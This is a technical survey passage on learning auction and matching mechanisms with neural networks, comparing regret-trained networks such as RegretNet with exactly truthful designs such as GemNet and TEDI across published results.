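Even without a conversion, one can compare the network's revenue with an upper limit on what any truthful auction can earn. Jiang and colleagues calculate such a limit by assigning a weight to every possible misreport. These weights turn each bidder's values into virtual values, much like Myerson's. For each profile of values, they add up the highest virtual value for each item, counting zero if all are negative. The limit is the average of this sum over profiles.

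The prices must balance like water flowing through pipes, so that the outflow from each type equals its probability plus the inflow from other types. Jiang and colleagues train a neural network to choose how each type's outflow is divided, then solve linear equations for flows that balance. Because the flows always balance, a badly trained network gives a limit that is too high, but never too low. With one bidder and two items, their best limit was 0.552, close to the true optimum of 0.549. With two bidders and two items, it fell from 1.186 on a grid with 2 levels per value to 0.892 with 50 levels.

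This mostly settles whether regret explained RegretNet's original lead in the second auction. The exactly truthful GemNet earns 0.878 according to Wang and colleagues, or 0.876 according to Jiang and colleagues, while RegretNet earned 0.878. A truthful auction can therefore achieve at least 0.014 of RegretNet's lead of 0.016. Dütting and colleagues were right about this auction, even though their argument was weak. (Wang and colleagues also give GemNet's revenue as 0.8979 in their text, but this must be a mistake, since it is above the ceiling.)

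Jiang and colleagues go further and say their ceiling shows that RegretNet overstates the achievable revenue. But the 0.908 they list for RegretNet, which is above the ceiling, is probably RegretFormer's revenue. It matches RegretFormer's published figure, and *GemNet*, by the same three researchers, uses the label "RegretNet" for whichever of the two networks did better. RegretNet's original revenue of 0.878 is below the ceiling.

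With three bidders and two items, GemNet earned 1.079 and the network listed as RegretNet earned 1.111, where the ceiling is 1.120. The comparison is inconclusive because regret could account for anywhere from none to all of the difference.

Jiang and colleagues also tested RegretNet on auctions with two items and several bidders for which theorists know the exact optimum. Each value is 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise a higher number.

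| Bidders | Higher value | Optimal revenue | RegretNet's revenue | Difference | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 12.740 | 12.805 | +0.065 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.150 | 9.174 | +0.023 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.477 | 7.502 | +0.024 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.722 | 6.680 | −0.042 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.831 | 7.837 | +0.006 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 4 | 7.984 | 7.998 | +0.014 | 0.040 |
| 8 | 4 | 8.000 | 8.000 | 0.000 | 0.036 |

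In the first row, the extra revenue is almost seven times the regret. In the fourth, the network has about as much regret as in the first but earns less than the truthful optimum. With eight bidders, someone almost always has the higher value for each item, so the optimal auction already collects nearly everything and allowing some regret can't add much revenue. A reader therefore can't use a fixed ratio to correct a published revenue for its regret.

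Okada and Mikami's exact optimum would allow the same test with continuous values. For two bidders and two items with values between 7 and 8, the best truthful auction earns about 14.786. If an auction reliably earns more than that, the excess must come from regret.

### What happens to revenue when bidders lie

All these revenue figures assume that bidders tell the truth. If some regret remains, a self-interested bidder may do better by lying. The papers on RegretNet, ALGnet and RegretFormer measure how much she could gain, but not how much revenue the seller would lose from her lie.

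The seller can lose much more revenue than a bidder gains by misreporting. In the one-parameter example, a bidder's best report is v/(2c), so a seller who faces strategic bidders earns 1/(12c) instead of the c/3 that truthful bidders would pay.

| c | Revenue if bidders are honest | Revenue if bidders lie | Seller's loss | Bidder's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | 0.267 | 0.104 | 0.163 | 0.0375 |
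| 0.527 | 0.1757 | 0.1581 | 0.0176 | 0.00046 |
| 0.5025 | 0.1675 | 0.1658 | 0.0017 | 0.000004 |

At c = 0.527, the bidder understates her value by 5% and gains 0.00046, while the seller loses 38 times as much and earns less than the 0.1667 the truthful auction would bring in. A bidder's utility is nearly flat around her best report, so a small lie gains her an amount proportional to its square, but it changes her payment in direct proportion to its size. The seller's loss therefore shrinks much more slowly than the regret does.

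The seller's loss has no general limit, even with one bidder. Suppose a seller offers an item for 0.7, but a flaw in the auction gives anyone who reports zero a 13% chance of winning it for free. A bidder who values the item at 0.8 gets 0.1 by buying it, or 0.104 on average by reporting zero. She gains 0.004 by lying, and the seller loses the entire 0.7. A 3% discount would fix this, because buying would then be worth 0.121 to her. The discount in Nisan's proof in effect protects the seller against bidders who take every profitable misreport.

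The usual reason to tolerate small regret is that small gains aren't worth the effort of finding them. This is partly right, because regret is calculated as if a bidder knew her rivals' exact reports, which she normally wouldn't in a sealed-bid auction, and could search the seller's network for the best response. An uninformed bidder can gain no more than the expected regret on average, and often gains much less. Under the half-price rule, for example, she gains nothing, although expected regret is 1/8.

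The argument is weaker when the same lie works for many values. In the example with c = 0.527, every bidder does best to understate her value by 5%, and she could discover this by trial and error in a repeated auction. Bidders could also learn more complicated patterns. ALGnet's misreporter learns to predict profitable lies across a distribution of profiles, and a bidder with access to the auction could train a similar network that needs only her own values as input.

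The incentive to search for a profitable misreport also depends on how much the items are worth. If they are worth up to a million dollars each, an average regret of 0.001 is $1,000 per auction. That average may come from a $100,000 gain in one auction out of a hundred, which would justify a good deal of searching.

With several bidders, one person's lie changes what is best for the others. In a first-price auction, for example, everyone bids lower because everyone else does. Recomputing payments at the misreports the test search has already found would be a quick first check on the seller's losses. For a realistic estimate, the bidders would have to keep adjusting to one another, using only what each would know in the real auction, until none wanted to change her report.

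## Does the method carry over to matching, budgets and other markets?

The search for misreports needs a way to measure what a participant gains by lying and a network that turns any report into an outcome, neither of which has to involve selling items. Since 2018, researchers have used similar training to match workers with firms, place public facilities, sell to bidders with limited budgets and auction airport slots. Participants can lie in different ways in each market, which affects how hard it is to find the most profitable lie.

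### Matching workers and firms

In a two-sided matching market, such as the one for medical residents, workers rank firms and firms rank workers, and nobody can pay for a better match. A matching is stable if no worker and firm both prefer each other to the partners they got. Economists proved in the early 1980s that no mechanism can always be both stable and truthful for everyone. Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained networks to explore this conflict in *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching*.

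Deferred acceptance, a widely used mechanism, is stable. Workers apply to firms in order of preference, and each firm keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest. Workers can't gain by lying, but firms sometimes can, as in this example from Ravindranath and colleagues:

| Participant | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Worker 1 | B, C, A |
| Worker 2 | B, A, C |
| Worker 3 | A, C, B |
| Firm A | 1, 2, 3 |
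| Firm B | 2, 3, 1 |
| Firm C | 3, 1, 2 |

Workers 1 and 2 both apply to firm B, which keeps worker 2, so worker 1 moves on to firm C. Firm A gets worker 3, its last choice. If firm A falsely claims that it would rather hire nobody than worker 3, worker 3 applies to firm C, which drops worker 1. Worker 1 then applies to firm A, which hires its first choice.

Random serial dictatorship puts the participants in random order and lets each choose a favourite among the partners still available. It is truthful, because a report affects only the participant's own choice. But it isn't stable. In the example, worker 2 and firm B are each other's first choice, yet it matches them only three times out of four. It can also give participants partners they find unacceptable, so it isn't individually rational.

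### Measuring gain without money

A ranking doesn't show how much more a worker likes one firm than another, so the gain from a lie has no single value. Ravindranath and colleagues define it through probabilities:

regret = max over misreports and over k of [chance of a top-k partner when lying − chance of a top-k partner when honest].

Here k counts only partners the participant finds acceptable. Suppose a worker who reports honestly gets her first, second and third choices with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and lying changes these to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Her chance of getting her first choice falls by 0.1, but her chance of getting one of her top two rises from 0.7 to 0.9, so the lie counts as a gain of 0.2.

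This measure is the most that any worker with the same ranking could gain by misreporting if her utilities are between 0 and 1. Any such utility function is a weighted mix of simple functions, each worth 1 for a partner among her top k choices and 0 otherwise. Her gain is the same mix of the changes in her chances of getting a top-k partner, so it can't exceed the largest of those changes. The worker in the example gains almost 0.2 if she likes her first two choices about equally and has little use for the third, but she loses if she cares only about the first.

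### Trying every lie

With four workers and four firms, each participant can rank the four possible partners and the option of staying unmatched in 5! = 120 ways. The inner loop can therefore try every misreport instead of searching by gradient, so the regret on each profile is exact. Training took 4.6 hours per setting on one graphics processor, with 50,000 updates, each on 1,024 new profiles. A linear program for the same market would need about 7 × 10^17 variables.

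Computing regret exactly removes a major weakness of the auction results, where a network can look truthful because the search missed profitable misreports. Regret here lies between 0 and 1, so the test set of 204,800 profiles gives average regret to within about 0.003 with 95% confidence.

The finite list of lies may also make regret easier to eliminate. In the one-parameter auction, no finite penalty weight brought regret to exactly zero, because the best misreport moves closer to the truth as the auction improves. A false ranking can't move gradually toward the true one, so the gain from a particular lie can reach zero at a steady slope. A large enough finite weight can then eliminate that gain.

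### Between deferred acceptance and serial dictatorship

The network outputs a probability for each possible match, and a lottery over matchings can always reproduce these probabilities. Matches that either partner calls unacceptable get probability zero, which guarantees individual rationality. For each worker and firm, the stability violation is

(the firm's average gain from switching to this worker) × (the worker's average gain from switching to this firm),

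with equal steps between ranks. Under serial dictatorship in the example, worker 2 and firm B have a violation of 0.111 × 0.167 = 0.019. The loss is λ × stability violation + (1 − λ) × regret, and training separate networks for different values of λ traces out the tradeoff.

With λ = 0, the network had almost no regret but poor stability, much like serial dictatorship. With λ close to 1, it came close to deferred acceptance. Some networks with λ in between balanced stability and regret better than any lottery between the standard mechanisms. When participants' preferences had little in common, these networks were almost as stable as deferred acceptance and had much less regret. When participants mostly agreed on who the best partners were, the networks were much more stable than serial dictatorship and had only slightly more regret.

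Networks trained mainly for truthfulness produced lower welfare than serial dictatorship. Ravindranath and colleagues take this as a sign that truthfulness is hard to combine with individual rationality, which serial dictatorship doesn't provide.

A lottery between existing mechanisms is a fairly weak baseline. The results may also matter less in large markets. Ravindranath and colleagues cite several theoretical papers showing that deferred acceptance becomes nearly truthful for both sides as some kinds of market grow, which leaves less for a learned mechanism to improve. They also used simulated preferences because they found no suitable public dataset.

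Trying every lie soon becomes impossible. With ten possible partners, each participant has 11! rankings, or about 40 million. Ravindranath and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- **Shorter lists.** If participants may list only their top three of ten partners, there are 720 full lists. But the limit can itself create a reason to lie, because a student who may list only three schools might leave out a popular one she is unlikely to get into.
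- **Structured preferences.** If the ten options lie on a line and everyone likes options less the further they are from a favourite, only 512 rankings are possible.
- **Continuous rankings.** The network could accept blends of rankings, so that the search could follow a slope as it does in auctions.

Alternatively, the search could try only swaps of two neighbours in the ranking, which leaves ten lies to check instead of 40 million. A result for rankings, similar to Carroll's theorem, shows that if no such swap is ever profitable, no other lie is either. But if some swaps give small gains, these could still add up to a larger gain from another lie, as they can in auctions.

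*Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples* (Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) uses a network to set the order of a serial dictatorship from public information about the participants. No report can change that order, so the method doesn't need to search for profitable misreports.

### Placing facilities

Suppose a town wants to build a library on a road. Residents report where they live, and each wants the library close to home. There are no payments, so the only way to make a lie unprofitable is to change where the library goes.

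If three residents live at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the town builds a library at the average of their reported locations, truthful reports put it at 0.5. The resident at 0.8 can move it closer to her, to 0.567, by reporting 1. If the town builds at the median instead, she can move the library only by reporting a location below 0.5, which moves it further from her, so the median rule is truthful.

Two facilities make the problem much harder. Suppose residents live at 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and the town places two libraries to minimize the total distance from residents to their nearest library, choosing the leftmost location when several are equally good. It builds at 0 and 0.7, which leaves the middle resident 0.3 from a library. If she reports 0.36, the best locations become 0 and 0.36, and she is 0.06 away. Small lies don't help her, because the libraries stay where they are until her report passes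 0.35.

Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes (2018), in *Deep Learning for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, trained networks to keep regret and the average cost to participants low. Economists have known all the deterministic truthful rules for placing one facility on a line since 1980, but Golowich and colleagues note that much less is known about placing several. Their networks matched or beat the best percentile rule, which builds at fixed percentiles of the reports, and the best dictatorial rule, which follows one participant's report.

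However, the benchmarks are exactly truthful while the networks are only "almost" truthful, so it is unclear, as with auctions, how much of the improvement depends on regret. This should be easier to settle here, because a location on a line is a single number and a tester can try a thousand of them. Rogowski and Dziubiński went further for a single facility on a road network, using rules simple enough for an exact proof of truthfulness.

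### Bidders with private budgets

*Deep Learning for Revenue-Optimal Auctions with Budgets* (Feng, Narasimhan and Parkes, 2018) extended RegretNet to bidders whose limited budgets are known only to them. Each bidder reports her values and her budget, and can lie about either. The search also has to exclude misreports that lead to a price she can't pay.

Suppose a second-price auction treats each bid as the smaller of the reported value and the reported budget. A bidder with value 0.8 and budget 0.4 loses to a rival who bids 0.5. She could win at a price of 0.5 by overstating her budget, but she couldn't pay. A search that ignored her real budget would find a gain of 0.3, even though the auction is truthful.

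Budgets also complicate the training gradient. The usual shortcut holds the misreport fixed while the network changes, which is justified only if the set of possible misreports stays the same. With a budget, that set can change because the network's prices determine which misreports are affordable.

The one-parameter auction, where a bidder who reports b wins with probability b and pays cb², shows the size of the error. Let c = 0.4, and take a bidder with value 0.8 and budget 0.324. Her best report would be 1, but she can afford only reports up to 0.9. Treating 0.9 as fixed gives a gradient of −0.17 in c. The correct gradient is −0.26, because raising c also lowers the highest report she can afford. The update has the right direction in this case but is about a third too small.

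Feng and colleagues report high revenue in auctions of several units to bidders with private budgets, including bidders who each want only one unit. In simpler settings with a known optimum, the networks came very close to it. They also adapted the method to BIC, where the search needs only one misreport for each set of true values a bidder might have, instead of one for each profile of all bidders' values.

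### Auctions of bundles

In a combinatorial auction, bidders report a value for every bundle of items. In 2026, Pham and colleagues trained a network called CAGraph for such auctions. It represents each bidder-bundle pair as a point in a graph and connects any two that can't both win, because they share an item or belong to the same bidder. Attention layers then pass information along these connections.

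The network is first trained to imitate the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which allocates the items to maximize the bidders' total value and charges each bidder for the loss she causes the others. VCG is truthful but often earns little. Once the network roughly reproduces VCG's allocations and payments, it is trained on the designer's own objective, with a penalty for regret. The search for misreports uses the usual gradient ascent, but with five items it has to adjust 31 bundle values at once.

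The table compares CAGraph's revenue with that of VCG and the best of the other truthful auctions that Pham and colleagues list. "Bundles" means that a random bonus or penalty changes the value of each bundle. In the "unequal" auctions, one bidder tends to have higher values.

| Auction | VCG | Best truthful baseline | CAGraph | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2, additive | 0.667 | 0.866 | 1.111 | 0.008 |
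| 2×5, additive | 1.671 | 2.251 | 2.671 | 0.010 |
| 2×2, bundles | 2.405 | 2.770 | 3.202 | 0.001 |
| 2×5, bundles | 5.838 | 7.280 | 7.774 | 0.005 |
| 2×2, bundles, unequal | 2.847 | 4.240 | 4.844 | 0.003 |
| 2×5, bundles, unequal | 6.987 | 11.140 | 12.123 | 0.006 |

In the last auction, CAGraph earned only 9% more than the best truthful baseline. Pham and colleagues emphasize that it earned 73.5% more than VCG, but VCG isn't designed to maximize revenue.

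No truthful auction can earn more than 0.892 in the first row's setting, so CAGraph's 1.111 must depend on bidders staying honest when they could gain by lying. Nobody has published a similar limit for the bundle auctions, so it is unclear how much of CAGraph's lead there has the same cause.

### Airport slots

Pham and colleagues also simulated an auction of four slots at Washington National Airport among JetBlue, Frontier, Spirit and Sun Country. They used no real bids, and instead estimated each airline's values from fares, seat counts and operating costs. The Jain index, which measures how evenly the bidders share the gains, is 1 if all four gain equally and 0.25 if one gets everything.

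| Mechanism | Revenue | Welfare | Jain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | $139,000 | $819,000 | 0.25 |
| CAGraph, welfare only | $150,000 | $814,000 | 0.35 |
| CAGraph, equal weights | $376,000 | $625,000 | 0.25 |
| CAGraph, revenue only | $391,000 | $418,000 | 0.25 |

When the goal was revenue, raising the target for the Jain index, a measure of fairness, from 0.25 to 0.875 reduced revenue by only 4.3%, compared with a 14.9% loss of welfare when the goal was welfare. But under the revenue goal, the airlines had very little left to share. At the highest target, they paid $379,054 for slots worth $379,313 to them, so the four airlines together kept $259. Pham and colleagues advise against maximizing revenue alone without protecting the bidders' share.

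Bidders who pay almost their full value would normally gain by understating it, yet this network's estimated regret was only 7 cents. The search may have missed profitable lies. The estimate may also be right, because the simulated airlines' values seem to vary only through time-of-day factors that all four share. The auction could then infer what a slot is worth to JetBlue from the other airlines' reports, and charge JetBlue that amount whatever JetBlue reported. Real airlines' values are unlikely to be so predictable.

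Pham and colleagues call their regret figures "a lower bound on true ex-post regret". They refer to a saved configuration instead of listing the search settings.

They also didn't measure regret after the last step, which turns the network's probabilities into a sale. That step isn't always possible when bundles overlap. Suppose each of the three possible pairs of three items has probability one half. No item is oversold on average, but any two pairs share an item, so only one pair can be sold at a time and no lottery can produce these probabilities. In the airport auction, a lottery matched the probabilities almost exactly on all 20,000 test profiles. When a lottery matches the probabilities, each bidder's expected allocation and payment stay the same, so regret should too, at least for bidders who don't mind risk.

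A second version repeats the lottery until at least one bundle sells. It raised average revenue to $536,000, but it changes each bidder's chances of winning, so the earlier regret figures don't apply to it.

### Use in real markets

No published work reports using a mechanism trained by searching for misreports in a real market. Airport slots are sometimes auctioned. In 2011, JetBlue paid $40 million for eight pairs of slots at Washington National, but that was an ordinary sealed-bid sale with fixed bundles. Before using CAGraph, a regulator would need realistic values to train it on and a regret test of the complete procedure, including the lottery.

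### What makes the search easy or hard

The size of a single report matters more than the number of participants, because the search changes only one report at a time.

| Market | One participant's report | Practical search |
|---|---|---|
| Facility on a line | 1 number | Try a fine grid |
| One item, private budget | 2 numbers | Try a grid, skip unaffordable outcomes |
| Matching, 4 possible partners | 120 rankings | Try all |
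| Auction, 10 items, additive values | 10 numbers | Gradient search from well-chosen starts |
| Matching, 10 possible partners | 40 million rankings | Restrict the rankings or make them continuous |
| Auction, 10 items, bundle values | 1,023 numbers | Gradient search, with little assurance |

A gradient search is less reliable when the outcome changes suddenly, even if reports are short, as with the two libraries or a price that just exceeds a budget. Restrictions on who can get what need not cause this problem if the network enforces them smoothly. In *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions With Differentiable Matching*, Curry, Lyi and colleagues (2022) trained auctions in which every bidder must receive an exact number of items, a requirement RegretNet can't guarantee to meet. They used the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales a table until its rows and columns have the right totals.

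Payments make lies easier to deter, though not easier to find. A seller can lower one bidder's price without changing what anyone else gets. But in a matching market, giving an honest worker a better chance at a firm usually reduces someone else's chance, which may give that person a new reason to lie.

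## When is it better to build truthfulness into the mechanism?

A designer can avoid the search for misreports by training only mechanisms in which no bidder can gain by lying. The loss then needs no regret penalty, and the result is truthful even if training goes badly. The designer must find a family of truthful mechanisms large enough to contain good ones, which is easy for a single bidder but harder when several bidders compete for the same items. In that case, researchers either exclude some possible mechanisms or do extra work to ensure that the auction never sells an item twice.

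### Price lists for one bidder

Suppose a seller offers one bidder this menu:

| Entry | Price |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Lamp | 0.667 |
| Chair | 0.667 |
| Both | 0.862 |

The bidder reports her values, and the auction gives her the menu entry with the highest reported value minus price. If the lamp is worth 0.9 to her and the chair 0.1, she would gain 0.233 from the lamp alone or 0.138 from both, and would lose money on the chair alone, so she gets the lamp. A lie could only get her another entry from the same menu, and none is better for her. The free entry makes the auction individually rational. For values uniform between 0 and 1, this menu is the optimal auction.

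The bidder's utility from any one menu entry is a linear function of her values. Her utility from the whole menu is the highest of these functions, so it is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as her values rise. Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson (2023), in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*, describe a 1987 theorem by Jean-Charles Rochet that also covers the converse, that every truthful one-bidder mechanism gives the bidder a convex utility whose slope is her allocation.

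In the one-parameter example, a truthful bidder wins with probability v and has utility (1 − c)v². The slope of that utility, 2(1 − c)v, equals her probability of winning only when c = 1/2, the setting that makes the mechanism truthful.

RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced alongside RegretNet, learns the entries and prices of such a menu by gradient descent, as does MenuNet, a similar network from 2019. During training, a softmax replaces the choice of the best entry so that revenue changes smoothly with prices. The finished auction uses the exact choice. With enough entries, these networks can approximate any truthful one-bidder mechanism, and researchers have used them to discover previously unknown optimal auctions.

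### Weights and boosts

With several bidders, choices from separate price lists can conflict. Affine maximizer auctions avoid this by choosing one outcome for everybody. They extend the VCG auction by giving each bidder i a weight w_i and each outcome k a boost b_k, and they pick the outcome with the highest score:

score of k = b_k + (sum over i of w_i × v_i(k)).

Here v_i(k) is bidder i's reported value for what she gets in outcome k. Her payment is

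p_i = (best score without bidder i − chosen outcome's score without bidder i) / w_i,

where "without bidder i" means leaving out her term in the sum.

Suppose two bidders with equal weights compete for a lamp, and the seller adds a boost of 0.5 to the outcome in which she keeps it. If the bidders' values are 0.8 and 0.3, the first bidder wins. Without the first bidder, the best score would have been 0.5, so the first bidder pays 0.5. This is Myerson's auction with its reserve price. If the second bidder instead had a weight of 2 and a value of 0.45, the second bidder would win with a score of 0.9 and pay 0.8/2 = 0.4.

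A bidder can't gain by lying. Her utility multiplied by her weight equals the chosen outcome's score at her true values, minus the best score without her. Her report can't change the best score without her, and reporting truthfully makes the auction choose the outcome with the highest score at her true values.

Researchers had tuned weights and boosts since 2004. Curry and colleagues also used training to choose the possible outcomes, including lotteries. They started with up to 4,096 random outcomes and trained for 9,000 steps. With two bidders and two items, the final auction used only 7 to 10 of these outcomes, none of them a lottery, so the whole auction can be written as a short list that a person can read. The boosts were highest when the seller kept both items, and higher when one bidder got both than when the items were split.

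Lotteries helped much more in an auction that the researchers designed to favor them, in which two bidders each wanted one of four items. Auctions with lotteries earned 2.06 on average over eight training runs, compared with 0.84 for auctions without them.

Affine maximizers can't represent every truthful auction, even for one item. Suppose the first bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the second's has density 2v on the same range. Myerson's optimal auction compares the virtual values 2v_1 − 1 and 1.5v_2 − 1/(2v_2), so the boundary between the two bidders' winning regions is curved. An affine maximizer compares two weighted sums, which always gives a straight boundary. How much revenue this restriction can cost in general is still largely unknown.

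### A separate menu for each bidder

GemNet, by Wang and colleagues, returns to menus, using a neural network to compute each bidder's menu from the other bidders' reports. The bidder gets the entry that is best for her according to the values she reports. Her own report can't change the menu, so she has no reason to lie. In principle, any truthful auction can take this form.

The bidders' choices must still be compatible, so that no item is oversold. RegretNet guarantees this with a softmax and uses a penalty to encourage truthfulness. *GemNet* does the reverse, using menus that guarantee truthfulness and a training penalty that discourages overselling. Wang and colleagues select a trained network that oversells by no more than 0.1% or 0.5%, depending on the auction, and then adjust its prices to eliminate the remaining overselling.

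Suppose the network offers Ann a lamp for 0.6 when Bob reports 0.7, and offers it to Bob for 0.15 less than whatever Ann reports. If Ann's value is 0.8, Bob's price is 0.65 and both take the lamp. The same happens whenever Ann's value is between 0.6 and 0.85. Raising Ann's price to 0.85 when Bob reports 0.7 removes the conflict. The new price still depends only on Bob's report, so Ann has no reason to lie.

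GemNet makes these adjustments on a grid of possible values. For each combination of the rivals' values, a mixed-integer solver searches for the smallest price changes that make the bidder prefer an entry compatible with the others' choices, whichever grid values she has. A solution always exists because the solver can raise the price of every entry except the free one until she prefers the free one.

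Real values can fall between grid points, so Wang and colleagues add safety margins. If neighbouring grid points are ε apart, each value in a profile is within ε/2 of the nearest one. Let L_a and L_p be the most that the network's allocations and prices can change per unit change in the rivals' values. For values up to 1 and m items, the solver makes the bidder's chosen entry better than every other entry by at least

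L_a(mε + mε²/2) + L_pε + ε.

This is meant to ensure that the bidder chooses the same entry at every profile near the grid point. The allocation in that entry can still change slightly with the rivals' values. For n bidders, the total change is at most nεL_a/2, so the solver leaves that much of each item unsold at the grid points. With both margins, the auction provably never oversells an item at any profile, on or off the grid. Truthfulness doesn't depend on the grid, and the proof doesn't establish whether the revenue is optimal.

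The published margin seems too small for additive bidders and three or more items. If every item's value changes by ε/2, the value of a bundle of m items changes by mε/2, but the proof allows only ε/2. The margin is still large enough for two items because it includes this allowance twice, once for each of the entries compared. Replacing the final ε with mε would repair the proof for more items, but it would also make the price changes larger.

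The adjustment also takes a lot of computation. With two bidders, two items and 100 levels per value, the solver would need about three years to adjust all 10,000 menus directly. Wang and colleagues cut this to about an hour by skipping menus that already worked, keeping most of the bidder's existing choices and using fewer grid points. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items. With three bidders and ten items, even two levels per value would give each bidder over a million menus to check.

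### Pricing every outcome

Long menus are a problem even with one bidder. Suppose she values each of ten items at 0 or 1, with equal probability. The best auction charges 1 per item and earns 5 on average, but a menu needs an entry for each of the 1,024 possible bundles. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Truthful Mechanisms without Discretization* that a learned menu earned only 81% of the optimum in this setting.

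Their own method, TEDI, learns a function that prices every possible allocation, including lotteries. In the ten-item example, this function can add up the probabilities of getting each item. The price may depend on the other bidders' reports but not on the bidder's own, so TEDI is truthful for the same reason as GemNet. It earned 98% of the optimum.

TEDI's network can only produce prices that are convex in the allocation. This excludes no truthful mechanism, and it makes the bidder's best choice easy to compute, because any local maximum of value minus price is then also a global maximum. To train the network, Ma and colleagues sample allocations at random, favouring those with high utility for the bidder, and update the samples as the prices change. TEDI therefore has an inner loop too, but errors in it reduce revenue rather than create profitable lies. The finished mechanism must still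 compute each bidder's best choice accurately.

TEDI works only for goods that the seller can copy, such as software or films. If there is only one of each item, two bidders can choose the same one, and TEDI has no equivalent of GemNet's price adjustment to prevent this.

Ma and colleagues compared TEDI with versions of GemNet and RegretNet they adapted to such goods. The table shows the seller's average profit when values are uniform between 0 and 1. The first row has only one bidder, which makes GemNet an ordinary learned menu, so the GemNet column gives that menu's result.

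| Setting | TEDI | GemNet | RegretNet (estimated regret) | Each item priced separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 10 items, no costs | 3.462 | 3.447 | 3.519 (0.003) | 2.500 |
| 3 bidders, 10 items, cost of 1 to create each | 1.729 | 1.481 | 1.905 (0.041) | 1.302 |
| 3 bidders, 30 items, cost of 0.5 per copy | 7.188 | 2.165 | 0.482 (0.076) | 5.622 |
| 10 bidders, 10 items, cost of 0.5 per copy | 7.314 | 4.683 | 3.129 (0.776) | 6.254 |

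RegretNet earned more than TEDI in the first two rows, but the search could easily find its regret. In the last two rows, it earned less and still had substantial regret, even though Ma and colleagues had tuned its settings. They suspect that the search for misreports becomes unstable with so many items. GemNet did slightly better than TEDI with three bidders and only two items, which suggests that TEDI's advantage comes from handling larger problems.

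### Does exact truthfulness cost revenue?

The next table compares the best exactly truthful auction in the published results with regret-trained networks, for ordinary auctions with one copy of each item. The figures in brackets are the average regret per bidder that You and colleagues found with their guided search. RegretFormer's results are for the looser of its two regret budgets.

| Auction | Exactly truthful | RegretNet | ALGnet | RegretFormer |
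|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1×2 | 0.549 (optimal menu) | 0.553 (0.0002) | 0.545 (0.0003) | 0.575 (0.0017) |
| 2×2 | 0.876 (GemNet) | 0.878 (0.0003) | 0.880 (0.0007) | 0.902 (0.0217) |
| 2×5 | 2.310 (GemNet) | not retested | not retested | 2.460 (0.0426) |
| 3×10 | 5.345 (affine maximizer) | 5.540 (0.0016) | 5.550 (0.0047) | 6.180 (0.3658) |
| 5×10 | 6.72 (separate Myerson) | 6.760 (0.0053) | 6.740 (0.0052) | not retested |

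With two items, exact truthfulness sacrifices almost no revenue. In the 2×2 auction, GemNet nearly matches RegretNet's revenue and comes within 1.8% of the ceiling computed by Jiang and colleagues. The simpler affine maximizer earned 0.868, within 1% of GemNet. RegretFormer has larger revenue leads, but also far more regret.

Regret training looks best in the 3×10 auction, where RegretNet earned 3.6% more than the affine maximizer with little regret. Nobody has published a revenue ceiling for this auction, so it is unclear how much of that lead a truthful auction could match. The affine maximizer may also be a poor benchmark, since it earned only 0.6% more than separate Myerson auctions. In the 5×10 auction, Curry and colleagues couldn't get the affine maximizer to earn more than separate Myerson auctions, and RegretNet earned only slightly more than they did.

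The affine maximizers' results may also reflect poor training instead of the limits of the family. Wang and colleagues tested two bidders and two items, with each value 3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 7. GemNet earned the optimal 12.740, while AMenuNet, a newer affine maximizer network, earned 10.285. But the optimum here is simply to offer each item for 7, which sells it 91% of the time. An affine maximizer can do almost exactly that with a boost of just under 7 for every item the seller keeps. (Wang and colleagues list separate Myerson auctions at only 10.922, which must be a mistake, since they would also earn 12.740.)

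Regret training can also perform poorly. In tests with three bidders and five items, GemNet earned 3.124 in revenue, while the better of RegretNet and RegretFormer earned 2.651. That was slightly less than the revenue from selling each item in a separate Myerson auction, and the estimated regret was still 0.011. Better tuning might have improved the RegretNet and RegretFormer results.

Poor training is easier to notice in an exactly truthful auction because it results in low revenue, which the seller can measure by simulating honest bidders. In a regret-trained auction, a profitable misreport that the search missed may instead result in high simulated revenue.

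### Choosing between them

With one bidder, or with goods that the seller can copy, the seller has little reason to train against regret. Menus and pricing functions can represent any truthful mechanism in these settings, and the seller doesn't need to search for profitable misreports afterwards. If the seller publishes the price list before the bidder reports, the bidder can also check that a truthful report gets her the best entry.

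For several bidders and two or three different items, GemNet is the best choice if the seller has enough computing power for the price adjustment. It earns nearly as much revenue as RegretNet, and its guarantee holds however well bidders search for profitable lies. For a single item, verifying monotonicity is simpler. With many items, a seller who needs an exact guarantee has to use either an affine maximizer or separate Myerson auctions. Trying both is worthwhile because the learned affine maximizer doesn't always earn more.

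Regret training makes the most sense when no exact method fits the problem, or when the designer wants to explore before settling on a mechanism. It lets a designer add a fairness goal or a new kind of constraint without working out a new family of truthful mechanisms. Studying a trained network may also reveal rules that can be turned into an exactly truthful auction.

Mechanisms with built-in truthfulness can also have this flexibility. *MenuNet* (2026), which is unrelated to the earlier auction network of the same name, assigns students to schools using menus that don't depend on a student's own ranking. Training then reduces envy between students and the waste of school places, and the mechanism stays truthful throughout. But this approach required a menu format that suits school choice, and a designer with an unusual market may not have a suitable format.

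Some sellers don't want a truthful auction. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) gives the example of Google, which moved to first-price auctions for selling ads in 2019 because bidders would find the simpler format more transparent. The designer of such an auction has to predict how bidders will shade their bids in equilibrium, and neither a regret penalty nor a truthful menu helps with that.
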